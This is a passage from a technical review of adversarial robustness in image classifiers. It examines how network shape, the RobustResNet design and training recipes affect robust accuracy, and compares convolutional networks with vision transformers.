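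Huang, Wang and colleagues used the higher weight decay in only one experiment. They compared their largest network, with widths 20, 20 and 8, with a WRN-34-12, which has almost the same number of parameters. With three training methods that used a decay of 0.0002, their network beat the WRN-34-12 by 0.85 to 1.63 points under AutoAttack. With a decay of 0.0005, 500,000 extra images, a cosine schedule and 400 epochs, the gain was 0.60 points. The gain may be smaller because the higher decay and the new shape provide some of the same benefit, but the extra data or longer training could equally explain it. Their network also needs twice the arithmetic of the WRN-34-12, so the comparison favors the new shape less than the similar parameter counts suggest.

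They also narrowed the last stage of three other kinds of network to 40% of its width, using plain adversarial training at the lower decay. At the best checkpoint, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 39.84% to 40.65% for VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutions without residual connections. It rose from 50.34% to 50.54% for DenseNet-121, which is within the usual noise, and from 49.98% to 50.54% for a network found by DARTS, an automated search method. But the narrowed DenseNet and DARTS networks have identical AutoAttack scores at both the best and last checkpoints, and identical scores under a version of C&W. Someone probably copied a row by mistake, so only the VGG result is reasonably clear, and it comes from a single pair of networks.

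If a smaller last stage works by reducing robust overfitting, the narrowed networks should lose less accuracy between their best and last checkpoints. The difference is in that direction but small. Under AutoAttack, VGG-11 lost 2.63 points before the change and 2.21 after it, and DenseNet-121 lost 3.18 before and 2.79 after. Training a standard and a narrowed WRN-34-10 four times each at both decay values, sixteen runs in total, would test the overlap directly.

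Controlled evidence about network shape is scarcer on ImageNet. Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a ResNet-50, scaled the whole network back up to its original parameter count, and trained it with the one-step method FastAT. At a bound of 4/255, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 30.48% to 31.14%, and clean accuracy from 55.45% to 56.63%. They report one result for each network. A ResNet-50 has four stages, so the best proportions for the three-stage networks used on CIFAR-10 do not transfer directly. Gowal and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2020), which extended a ResNet to 638 layers, as the most systematic study of depth on ImageNet. That study varied depth without trading it against width.

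### The search for a depth share

Huang and colleagues trained two larger grids of networks. The first has 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers, and the number of blocks in each stage takes one of seven values from 2 to 11. The second has 512 networks, and the widening factor of each stage takes one of eight values from 4 to 20. They used their baseline TRADES recipe, with a penalty of 6, a weight decay of 0.0002, and the same training length and learning-rate cuts as in the 125-network grid. They say they repeated each experiment several times with different seeds.

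Huang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test whether larger networks were more robust. Across all pairs of networks, it compares how often the larger one is more robust with how often it is less robust. A value of 1 means the larger network is always more robust, and 0 means it is more robust as often as it is less robust. They found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width.

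Extra blocks may still have an effect. Suppose a block added to the first stage always helps and one added to the last stage always hurts. Across a grid that adds blocks to every stage, the two effects would largely cancel, and total depth would hardly correlate with robustness. The rankings suggest that something like this happened. Among networks with the same number of blocks, the most robust ones divided most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had fewer in the last, while the least robust ones did the opposite.

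A block takes about the same amount of arithmetic in every stage, so networks with equal widths and the same total number of blocks take almost the same amount of arithmetic. The ranking by depth is therefore a fair comparison, unlike the 125-network grid when its networks were matched by parameters. The ranking by width is less fair because arithmetic grows with the square of the width. For example, widths of 12, 15 and 6 have the same total as 11, 11 and 11 but take about 12% more arithmetic.

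From the top-ranked networks, Huang and colleagues derived two proportions. Blocks should follow the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 across the three stages, and widening factors should follow 2 : 2.5 : 1. They then kept these proportions and asked how to divide a fixed amount of arithmetic between depth and width. If $D$ is the total number of blocks and $W$ is the sum of the three widening factors, the depth share is

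$$\frac{D}{D+W}$$

In tests of depth shares from 0.3 to just under 0.95 at several budgets, robust accuracy rose steadily up to a share of about 0.7 and then fell quickly.

For a budget of 5 billion multiplications, their rule gives a network with 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. The blocks add up to 35 and the factors to 15, so the depth share is 35/50, or 0.7. With two convolutions per block and four other layers, this network has 74 layers. Standard networks are much shallower for their width:

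| Network | Total blocks | Sum of widening factors | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 12 | 60 | 0.17 |
| WRN-28-10 | 12 | 30 | 0.29 |
| WRN-46-15 | 21 | 45 | 0.32 |
| WRN-70-16 | 33 | 48 | 0.41 |
| 5-billion network from the rule | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |

The table helps to reconcile the groups' findings. The deeper network that Gowal and colleagues preferred has a share of only 0.32, and no network in their grid exceeds 0.41. Their preference for depth agrees with the rule over that range, but their results can't confirm a peak at 0.7.

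The depth share is also a slightly odd quantity, since it adds block counts to widening factors. Expressing width in channels would change the value 0.7 without changing any network. Under the rule, the best ratio of depth to width is the same at every budget. Arithmetic is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so if depth and width grow in proportion, each should grow with the cube root of the budget. Eight times the arithmetic should then allow twice the depth and twice the width. The networks that Huang and colleagues list fit this. At 40 billion multiplications, the rule gives 68 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30.

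Huang and colleagues report that scaling depth and width together improves a small network's accuracy under C&W by about 2 points more than scaling depth alone and about 1 point more than scaling width alone. They also report that their scaling rules improve on standard wide residual networks by about 2.5 points in total under AutoAttack. That total includes the effect of dividing blocks and widths unevenly among the stages, so it overstates what the choice of 0.7 contributes.

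Networks that need the same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of time to train. The 5-billion network probably trains more slowly than WRN-28-10 because it has more than two and a half times as many layers, and they are narrower. A researcher with a fixed number of training hours might therefore prefer a lower depth share than one with a fixed number of multiplications.

Huang and colleagues also varied kernel size, which is another way to use a fixed budget. A 5 × 5 kernel has 25 weights for each pair of channels instead of 9, so one such convolution uses nearly as much of the budget as three 3 × 3 convolutions. They tried sizes from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 in each stage, 64 combinations in all, and found that larger kernels generally did not help. When they enlarged the images to 128 × 128 pixels, larger kernels began to help, but robustness was lower than on the original images,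 so they kept 3 × 3 kernels.

### Whether 0.7 survives another recipe

Huang and colleagues did not repeat their search for the ratio of depth to width at a weight decay of 0.0005. They used their advanced recipe, which includes weight averaging, to train networks built to the rule, but those experiments compared finished designs and did not vary the ratio.

There is good reason to expect the peak to move, because the recipe combined a low weight decay with a TRADES penalty of 6, and earlier experiments suggest that both choices hold back wide networks. Pang and colleagues gained more from width at the higher decay, and Wu and colleagues found that their widest network needed a penalty of 18. A search under these settings would therefore tend to favor narrow networks. The best share at a weight decay of 0.0005, or with a larger penalty, could be below 0.7, though how far below is unknown.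 The peak could also stay where it is if very deep networks need stronger regularization as much as wide ones do.

One later result gives the rule some indirect support. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 (depth share 0.62) beat a WRN-70-16 (0.41) at equal training compute. But the WRN-82-8 also had far fewer parameters and was trained on more and better images, so depth may have contributed little to the result.

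Testing the share properly would not take very much compute. Six shares, two values of weight decay and four runs of each combination would make 48 runs. At a budget of 5 billion multiplications, each run needs about as much arithmetic as training a WRN-28-10, which took an hour and a half on the hardware Gowal and colleagues used. The whole experiment would take about 72 hours on that hardware, or somewhat more because the deeper networks run more slowly.

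### Theories of why shape matters

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their results with the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. For a fully connected network with $n$ layers, $h_j$ units in layer $j$, and independent normally distributed weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they derive the bound

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

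Every factor grows with width, and every extra layer adds another. Some researchers take this to mean that larger networks are less stable under attack, and that adversarial training must therefore balance capacity against stability.

The argument about width depends on how the weights scale. A common initialisation for ReLU networks sets $\sigma_j = \sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, so wider layers start with smaller weights. If all layers have the same width $h$, each factor becomes $2\sqrt{h}\cdot\sqrt{2/h} = 2\sqrt{2}$, and the width cancels. The bound then no longer predicts that wide networks are less stable, although it still grows with depth. Weight decay also changes $\sigma_j$, and Huang, Wang and colleagues use the same formula to explain why decay helps, so the theory implies that the effect of architecture depends on the training recipe.

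The bound also does not single out the last stage. In the version for convolutions, a layer with a 3 × 3 kernel, $c$ input and output channels and an $m \times m$ grid contributes a factor of $(2m-2)\sqrt{c}\,\sigma$. In a WRN-34-10, this factor is about $784\sigma$ in the first stage, $537\sigma$ in the second and $354\sigma$ in the third. With equal $\sigma$, removing a block from the first stage would lower the bound the most, but doing so made the network less robust in the experiments.

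Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis considers only neighbouring layers, and they add measurements on trained networks. Narrowing the last stage lowered the whole network's measured rate of change (its Lipschitz constant) and made its predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the constant but improved neither stability nor robust accuracy, so a lower constant is not enough to improve either. They conjecture that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, which is plausible but untested.

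According to Huang and colleagues' summary, another theoretical paper, *Robustness in Deep Learning: The Good (Width), the Bad (Depth), and the Ugly (Initialization)* (2022), shows that width helps robustness in heavily overparameterised networks, while depth helps only under certain initialisations. If this carries over to trained residual networks, changing the initialisation, which is part of the training recipe, could change whether the deep or the wide network is more robust. None of the three grids can test this, because they varied the architecture but not the initialisation method.

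### The gain from size under different recipes

Huang and colleagues also scaled standard wide residual networks, with the same depth and width factors in every stage, using TRADES and the lower decay. Averaged over three runs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.66% for WRN-28-10, 51.97% for WRN-34-12, 52.63% for WRN-46-14 and 52.80% for WRN-70-16. The largest network has seven times the parameters of the smallest, and its robust accuracy is 1.14 points higher, a difference of about six standard errors.

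The same increase in model size improves robust accuracy much more under stronger recipes. With CutMix and weight averaging but no added images, Rebuffi and colleagues gained 2.57 points, from 57.50% to 60.07%. With real or generated extra images, the gain averaged 3.0 points in the five pairs described earlier. A researcher who used only Huang and colleagues' recipe would reasonably conclude that a larger model adds little robustness for the extra compute, while one who used only the later recipes would conclude that the increase is worthwhile. The recipes differ in so many ways that the larger gains can't be attributed to higher weight decay alone.

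One result from Huang and colleagues breaks the pattern. With plain adversarial training, WRN-46-14 reaches 52.95% accuracy under C&W and WRN-70-16 reaches 50.52%, even though the larger network leads by 0.45 points under PGD-20. This 2.43-point drop is far larger than the noise they report. It could be a real failure of the largest network under a weak recipe, gradient masking, or a misprint. An AutoAttack result for these networks would help determine which.

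The table below collects the four claims about size and shape. "Matched" refers to the budget, since every grid used one recipe throughout.

| Claim | Recipe | Budget matched | Evaluation | Repeated under another recipe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger is better | Gowal and colleagues: plain training, decay 0.0005 | Training length only | Strong attacks, better of two runs | Yes, with TRADES at 0.0002 and with added images | Holds for standard shapes at a fixed training length, with gains that depend on the recipe; can fail at fixed compute |
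| Deeper beats wider | Gowal and colleagues: as above; Huang and colleagues: TRADES, decay 0.0002 | Parameters, arithmetic and time in one pair; arithmetic in the search | Strong attacks for the pair; repeated runs in the search | The direction, yes; the 0.7 share, not at 0.0005 | Probably true for moderate changes to standard networks; the best share is uncertain |
| A smaller last stage helps | Huang, Wang and colleagues: plain training, decay 0.0002 | Smaller on every budget when only the last stage shrinks | PGD-20, single runs; AutoAttack in later tests | Yes, with TRADES at 0.0002; once at 0.0005 with extra data | Well supported at 0.0002; the gain at 0.0005 may be much smaller |
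| Width hurts | Wu and colleagues: TRADES, penalty 6, decay not stated | Depth and training length | PGD; the sign reverses under C&W, FAB and Square | Yes, and width helps at higher penalties and in all eight comparisons at 0.0005 | Not supported as a general claim |

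## Architectural gains under stronger recipes

Most evidence for new architectures comes from basic training recipes, with about 100 epochs, low weight decay and no weight averaging. Whether a design is worth adopting depends on whether its lead persists under better training. For the two designs with the most published results, the lead usually shrinks, and improving the training of an ordinary wide residual network raises robustness more than switching to either design does.

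### One network with two recipes

Huang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with their baseline recipe and measured 52.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 57.20% with a network of the same depth and width. Neither group used extra data, and both used TRADES with ten attack steps of size 2/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 85.5% and 85.3%. These are the other settings:

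| Setting | 52.80% network | 57.20% network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Training length | 100 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tenfold cuts in the learning rate | Epochs 75 and 90 | Epochs 100 and 150 |
| Momentum | Standard | Nesterov |
| Weight averaging | None | Over about 400 steps |
| Activation | ReLU | SiLU |
| TRADES penalty | 6 | Not stated |
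| Checkpoint | Not stated | Best on validation images |
| Published score | Mean of three runs | Better of two runs |

(The 200 epochs are Gowal and colleagues' standard length without extra data, which they presumably kept for this network.)

The difference in weight decay matters less than it seems because the second recipe uses a larger batch, so its decay per epoch is only 25% stronger.

The other differences include longer training, the larger batch, weight averaging and SiLU. Gowal and colleagues measured the gain from each separately on a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training, and these gains add up to 3.80 of the 4.40 points. Gains measured separately on one network may not add up on another, but they nearly did in one case. Combining TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and the larger batch on a WRN-34-20 gained 3.91 points, while their separate gains on the WRN-28-10 add up to 4.00.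 Ordinary, well-known settings therefore probably explain most of the gap.

Huang and colleagues' largest new network, RobustResNet-A4, scored 56.29% with their baseline recipe. That is 3.49 points better than their own WRN-70-16, but 0.91 points worse than the WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues later took the same depth and width to 60.07% with CutMix and weight averaging, still without added images. The published scores of this one network shape therefore span 7.27 points, about twice the lead of the new architecture. (Anyone who counts SiLU as architecture should take perhaps half a point off the recipe's share.)

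### What RobustResNet changes

RobustResNet combines a new residual block with the scaling rule that gives a network a depth share of 0.7. Huang and colleagues replaced the standard block, with its two 3 × 3 convolutions, in four steps:

1. They switched to a bottleneck block, in which a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution processes them, and another 1 × 1 convolution increases the number again.
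2. They split the 3 × 3 convolution into four parallel ones, each working on its own share of the channels.
3. They divided the channels into eight groups and chained the groups together, so that the output of one group's convolution feeds into the next.
4. They added a modified squeeze-and-excitation module, which computes a weight for each channel from the content of the image.

They tested every step on a network with the depth and width of WRN-70-16, using the baseline recipe (robust accuracy in per cent):

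| Block | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-100, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.78 | 54.52 | 27.24 |
| Bottleneck | 57.49 | 55.07 | 28.61 |
| With parallel convolutions | 57.50 | 55.53 | 28.80 |
| With chained groups | 59.48 | 56.94 | 29.65 |
| With the modified module | 60.48 | 57.78 | 29.91 |

All five networks have between 262 and 270 million parameters and use about 39 billion multiplications per image, so neither parameter count nor computation explains the 3.26-point gain under C&W on CIFAR-10. Training time may still differ, because a GPU must process the chained groups one after another. Chaining contributes the most on CIFAR-10, while switching to a bottleneck contributes the most on CIFAR-100. The parallel convolutions add little. Under PGD-20, they add nothing on CIFAR-10 and seem to lose 0.45 points on CIFAR-100.

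The squeeze-and-excitation module shows how a small change in wiring can matter. In its standard form it multiplies each channel by a weight $s$ between 0 and 1, and adding it to the bottleneck block lowered accuracy under C&W by 0.55 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that the module suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. They added a connection that carries the channel $x$ around the module, which changes the output from $sx$ to

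$$x + sx = (1+s)\,x$$

The module can now at most double a channel and can never switch one off. This version raised accuracy by 0.88 points at the same module size, and by 0.98 points with a smaller module.

The scaling rule adds almost nothing to the robust accuracy of the largest network once the new block is in place. With the block alone, the WRN-70-16 shape reaches 57.78% under C&W, and RobustResNet-A4, which adds the new proportions, reaches 57.90%. However, the rule cuts the parameter count from 270 million to 147 million. In their summary, Huang and colleagues credit the block with about 3 points, the scaling rule with about 2.5, and the two together with a little over 3.5, so here too the gains overlap heavily, even under one recipe.

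### The lead under different losses

Huang and colleagues compared four sizes of RobustResNet with wide residual networks that need about the same arithmetic. Each RobustResNet has little more than half the parameters of its counterpart. The table gives its lead in points. All runs used the baseline schedule and decay, and only the training loss changed:

| Comparison | TRADES, AutoAttack | Plain, C&W | TRADES, C&W | MART, C&W |
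|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and WRN-28-10 | 2.76 | 5.09 | 2.57 | 1.54 |
| A2 and WRN-34-12 | 3.52 | 5.63 | 3.21 | 2.40 |
| A3 and WRN-46-14 | 3.21 | 4.65 | 3.10 | 2.20 |
| A4 and WRN-70-16 | 3.49 | 7.33 | 3.38 | 3.18 |

RobustResNet beats the WideResNet in every comparison, but its lead is at least one and a half times as large with plain adversarial training as with TRADES. The lead shrinks because TRADES helps the WideResNets but not the RobustResNets. Switching from plain training to TRADES raises the WRN-28-10 from 50.97% to 53.15% under C&W, while RobustResNet-A1 slips from 56.06% to 55.72%. The next two sizes show the same pattern. The 7.33-point lead over the WRN-70-16 under plain training is best ignored, because that network's score of 50.52% is suspiciously low.

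If each network is trained with whichever of the three losses works best for it, the leads range from 2.9 to 3.5 points. A matched comparison with plain training would thus have overstated the advantage by up to about two points. C&W is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and the accuracy of networks from plain training often drops more from C&W to AutoAttack, so TRADES may help RobustResNet more than these figures suggest. The difference between the architectures is still much larger than the noise of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

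### The 61.1% result

The most prominent claim for RobustResNet is 61.1% robust accuracy without extra data. RobustResNet-A4 reached this with the 400-epoch advanced recipe plus CutMix, following Rebuffi and colleagues. The training attack also changed. Its first five steps have a size of 0.1, larger than the whole permitted range of 0.063, so each sends nearly every pixel value to one end of its range. Five steps of 0.01 then refine the result. Huang and colleagues do not report which weight decay or activation they used in these runs.

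A breakdown of the 61.1% needs the same networks under both recipes (robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent):

| Network | Baseline recipe | With CutMix and averaging | Gain from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 51.66 | 57.50 | 5.84 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 54.42 | 59.39 | 4.97 |
| WRN-70-16 | 52.80 | 60.07 | 7.27 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 56.29 | 61.10 | 4.81 |

The smaller design's lead falls from 2.76 to 1.89 points, and the larger one's from 3.49 to 1.03. If single runs vary by 0.23 points, the first drop is about two standard errors and the second about seven. But the wide networks' scores in the third column come from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the standard errors account only for seed noise, not for differences between the two groups' code and settings.

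In the conference version of their paper, Huang and colleagues chart how the best score without extra data has risen. They label the step from 57.20% to 60.07% "Augmentations" and the step from 60.07% to 61.10% "Architecture". On their own chart, the better recipe raised the score almost three times as much as the new network did.

The saving in size also shrinks, but by less. With the baseline recipe, RobustResNet-A1 beats a WRN-70-16 by 1.62 points with a fourteenth of the parameters. With the stronger recipes, A1 trails by 0.68 points, and only the larger RobustResNet-A2 matches the WRN-70-16, at 60.00%. A2 has about a seventh of the WRN-70-16's parameters and needs little more than a quarter of the arithmetic, so it is still much easier to store and run.

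### WRN-34-R under four training methods

WRN-34-R is the wide residual network with a narrow last stage (widening factors of 20, 20 and 8) that Huang, Wang and colleagues compared with a WRN-34-12. They trained both networks with four methods. The last of these, RST, applies TRADES to CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images. These were the scores under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Method | WRN-34-12, best | WRN-34-R, best | Lead at best checkpoint | Lead at last checkpoint |
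|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.18 | 50.03 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| MART | 51.21 | 52.48 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| TRADES | 51.83 | 53.46 | 1.63 | 2.42 |
| RST, extra images | 60.96 | 61.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The bottom row is especially useful because one group trained both networks with a strong recipe. The lead at the best checkpoint is the smallest of the four, and with one run per network it is less than two standard errors from zero. It is about one point smaller than the lead with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, a difference of a little over two standard errors.

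But under AutoAttack, the lead does not shrink steadily as the recipes improve. Plain training gives the lowest scores in the table and also a smaller lead than TRADES. Under PGD-20, the lead falls from 2.26 points with plain training to 1.65 with TRADES, 1.18 with MART and 0.95 with extra images. Testing only with PGD-20 would therefore have shown a much more regular pattern than AutoAttack supports.

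The lead also depends on the checkpoint. With TRADES and MART, it is 0.8 to 0.95 points larger at the end of training than with early stopping, because the WRN-34-12 shows more robust overfitting. With extra images, neither network overfits noticeably, and the lead is about the same at both checkpoints. Part of the narrow last stage's benefit at the final checkpoint is therefore reduced overfitting, which early stopping or more data would also provide.

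In a replication by a separate group, Huang and colleagues later trained each of the two networks three times with TRADES and found a lead of 1.26 points, compared with the original 1.63. On CIFAR-100, Huang, Wang and colleagues found leads of 0.78 points with plain training, 0.38 with TRADES and 1.71 with MART. They did not repeat the experiment with extra images on that dataset.

### Comparisons with extra and generated images

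RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.70% with the advanced recipe and 500,000 extra images. The best WRN-28-10 listed beside it, from Gowal and colleagues, scored 62.80%. The lead has apparently fallen from 2.76 points to 0.90, but the two networks trained under different conditions. Gowal and colleagues used a cosine schedule, SiLU and a larger share of extra images in each batch. They also appear to have used their own re-extracted images, whereas Huang and colleagues used the original set. Since the re-extracted images seem to add 0.7 to 0.8 points, the lead might have been about 1.6 points if both networks had used the same images.

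The same comparison includes four other wide networks, all WRN-28-10s trained with 500,000 extra images but using different published methods. Their scores range from 59.53% to 62.80%, so RobustResNet-A1's lead ranges from 0.90 to 4.17 points, depending on which one is the baseline.

Huang and colleagues quote a lead of 1.2 points, which they measured against a WRN-34-R at 62.54%. (This is almost a point above the 61.56% in the previous table, probably because the higher score comes from a version with weight averaging.) RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-34-R hardly changes, from 1.19 points with the baseline recipe to 1.16 with extra images. WRN-34-R beats WRN-28-10 by 1.57 points with the baseline recipe but trails the WRN-28-10 trained by Gowal and colleagues by 0.26. WRN-34-R has almost twice the parameters and needs almost four times the arithmetic, so its design is unlikely to explain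 the reversal. More likely, Gowal and colleagues trained their network unusually well.

With generated images, the remaining lead is smaller still. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the depth, width, residual block and activation of a WRN-70-16 and trained it with 50 million generated images. It reached 71.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the standard WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues had trained with the same number of images. Peng and colleagues report gains of 1 to 3 points across their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so this lead of 0.38 points is well below their usual range. It is about two standard errors if single runs vary by 0.12 points, and it too comes from comparing results from different groups.

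### Repairing weak recipes or approaching a limit

The leads may be shrinking because a better architecture and a better recipe fix the same problem, as a narrow last stage and stronger weight decay may do. In that case, a researcher can often get the benefit by retuning an old network. Another explanation is that all good networks are approaching a common limit, near which every improvement looks small. The new design would then still be better, but the benchmark scores would be too close together to show it.

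The effect of network size is hard to reconcile with a common limit. The advantage of a WRN-70-16 over a WRN-28-10 grows from about 1 point with the baseline recipe to about 3 with extra or generated images, whereas a common limit should narrow the gap as training improves. Scores above 70% with generated images also rule out an absolute limit near 61%. The 50,000 original images could still impose a limit, but then more data should have restored the new designs' lead, and so far it hasn't.

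The results with different losses suggest that the gains from architecture and recipe overlap. Under C&W, TRADES improves the wide networks but not RobustResNets, with scores between 55% and 58%. The same RobustResNets improve by about 5 points under AutoAttack when the whole recipe changes, so they still had plenty of room to improve. The gains from the block and the scaling rule also overlap in the baseline, where scores are several points below what either kind of network can reach.

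Tuning effort may also explain some of the shrinkage. Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, most of them with the baseline recipe, and picked the block and proportions that did best. Some of those choices will suit that recipe in particular. The groups behind the stronger recipes developed them on wide residual networks. Tuning therefore favors RobustResNet in the baseline comparison and the wide networks in the others. Nobody has tuned both architectures equally under a strong recipe, so RobustResNet's remaining lead of one or two points without extra data could understate or overstate the benefit of its architecture.

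A modest experiment would settle much of this by training a WRN-28-10 and a RobustResNet-A1 in the same code, each four times with the baseline recipe and four times with the advanced one. At the speed Gowal and colleagues report for a WRN-28-10, the sixteen runs would take about 30 hours on their hardware, or somewhat longer if the chained convolutions slow the new block down. Adding a second value of weight decay to each recipe would double the number of runs and show whether the lead depends on that setting.

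## Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Nearly all the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning that each layer combines values from neighbouring positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its self-attention layers can then combine information from all the patches, however far apart they are. This is a much bigger change than adding a few blocks, and early studies credited it with making networks more robust. Later studies made the training recipes more similar and then tuned them for particular networks, and each step changed the result of the comparison.

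### The early claim and the activation function

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (2021) suggested that convolutions may harm adversarial robustness. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reported that transformers trained on enough data are more robust to corrupted and unusual images. Bai, Mei and colleagues argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these comparisons were unfair. Studies typically compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million, and the models also differed in training data, training length and augmentation.

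Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, both classified about 77% of clean images correctly. The transformer looked more robust under AutoAttack, with 22.1% accuracy against the ResNet's 17.8%, when each pixel value could change by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. At 4/255, the standard bound on ImageNet and the one used in the ImageNet results below, both models had zero accuracy.

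They then trained both networks adversarially on a one-step attack, with the same images, bound and number of epochs (all in per cent):

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The transformer leads by 9.09 points under AutoAttack when each network uses its usual activation function. When the ResNet-50 also uses GELU, the two scores are within 0.01 points of each other. A match that close is partly luck, since the choice of test images alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.2 points. But the choice of activation function accounts for essentially the whole gap, and GELU works equally well in either type of network.

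The rest of the recipe differed between the two models. The ResNet-50 used SGD, step cuts in the learning rate and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW, a cosine schedule, mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random distortions. The abstract says that convolutional networks can be as robust if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes", but only the activation function transferred successfully. AdamW made the ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. A later summary, *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), reports instead that the study unified optimisers and augmentation, and that AdamW and strong augmentation closed the gap.

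Training both networks with the same recipe would have produced opposite results depending on the recipe. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S scored 31.9% under PGD-100, 8.4 points below the GELU ResNet-50. With AdamW, the ResNet-50 collapsed, so the transformer would have won by a huge margin. Because the recipe affects the two networks so differently, neither comparison provides much evidence about the architectures. The published tie is closer to a comparison of separately tuned networks, though neither network's recipe came from a systematic search.

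### Why a shared recipe favours one type

The gradients in a transformer's attention layers differ greatly in size, so with SGD, a learning rate that suits some weights is far too small or too large for others. AdamW largely avoids this problem by using a separate step size for each weight.

A convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image and has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer has to learn much of this from its training images, so in ordinary training it overfits without strong augmentation. Adversarial perturbations make the augmented images harder still, and they can become too hard for the transformer to learn from. DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5 when Bai and colleagues used full augmentation from the start, but about 44% when they increased its strength gradually over the first ten epochs.

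Augmentation alone can also make one architecture look more robust than another. Bai and colleagues tested DeiT-S and a ResNet-50, neither adversarially trained, on an attack that pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding CutMix to the ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. CutMix alters training images in much the same way as this attack, so using it is close to training against it.

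DeiT-S kept its lead on unusual and corrupted (but not adversarial) images after similar changes to the ResNet-50's training recipe, and Bai and colleagues credited self-attention for this lead. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this explanation and identifies several other useful features of the transformer design.

### A recipe tuned for transformers

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) searched for a better adversarial training recipe by training 32 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Most were small versions of XCiT, a transformer whose attention relates channels instead of patches. Their recipe drops all heavy augmentation, raises AdamW's weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5, and increases the perturbation bound gradually over the first ten epochs. On the full dataset, these changes raised the robust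 accuracy of XCiT-S12 by 13.08 points. Lighter augmentation contributed 9.42 points, higher weight decay 3.00, and the gradual bound 0.66.

They also tried the recipe on DeiT-S, on PoolFormer (which replaces attention with simple pooling) and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned with ideas from transformers (robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent):

| Network | Usual transformer recipe | Light recipe |
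|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08 | 44.44 |

ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, fails completely with the usual recipe but comes first with the light one. PoolFormer's training collapsed at the light recipe's weight decay of 0.5, so its result uses the old value.

Much of the paper compares XCiT-S12 with the GELU ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues, which had scored 35.51%. The transformer trails it by 6.81 points with the usual recipe and leads by 6.27 with the light one. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that switching to transformers can greatly improve robustness. But they took the ResNet-50's score from the earlier paper and did not search for a better recipe for it, so their comparison, like the early ones, favors the model that got more tuning, this time the transformer. Their own ConvNeXt-T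 beats XCiT-S12 by 2.66 points at a similar size, which is evidence against a general advantage for transformers.

The strength of the training attack also interacted with model size. Trained on a one-step attack, XCiT-L12 scored 43.78%, less than the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has under half the parameters. Training on a two-step attack raised XCiT-L12 to 47.60%. The problem had not shown up under PGD-10, where the one-step XCiT-L12 scored 0.72 points higher than XCiT-M12.

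### Pre-training, stems and augmentation

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the training recipe in stages for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They first trained adversarially for 50 epochs from random weights with basic augmentation. Next they started from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images, then added heavy augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging, and finally extended training to 300 epochs.

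They also varied the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A standard transformer has a patch stem, which converts each patch to a vector in one step. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution through several small convolutions and adds little to the network's size. These were the robust accuracies under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, in per cent, with each column adding to the previous one:

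| Network | Random weights | Pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
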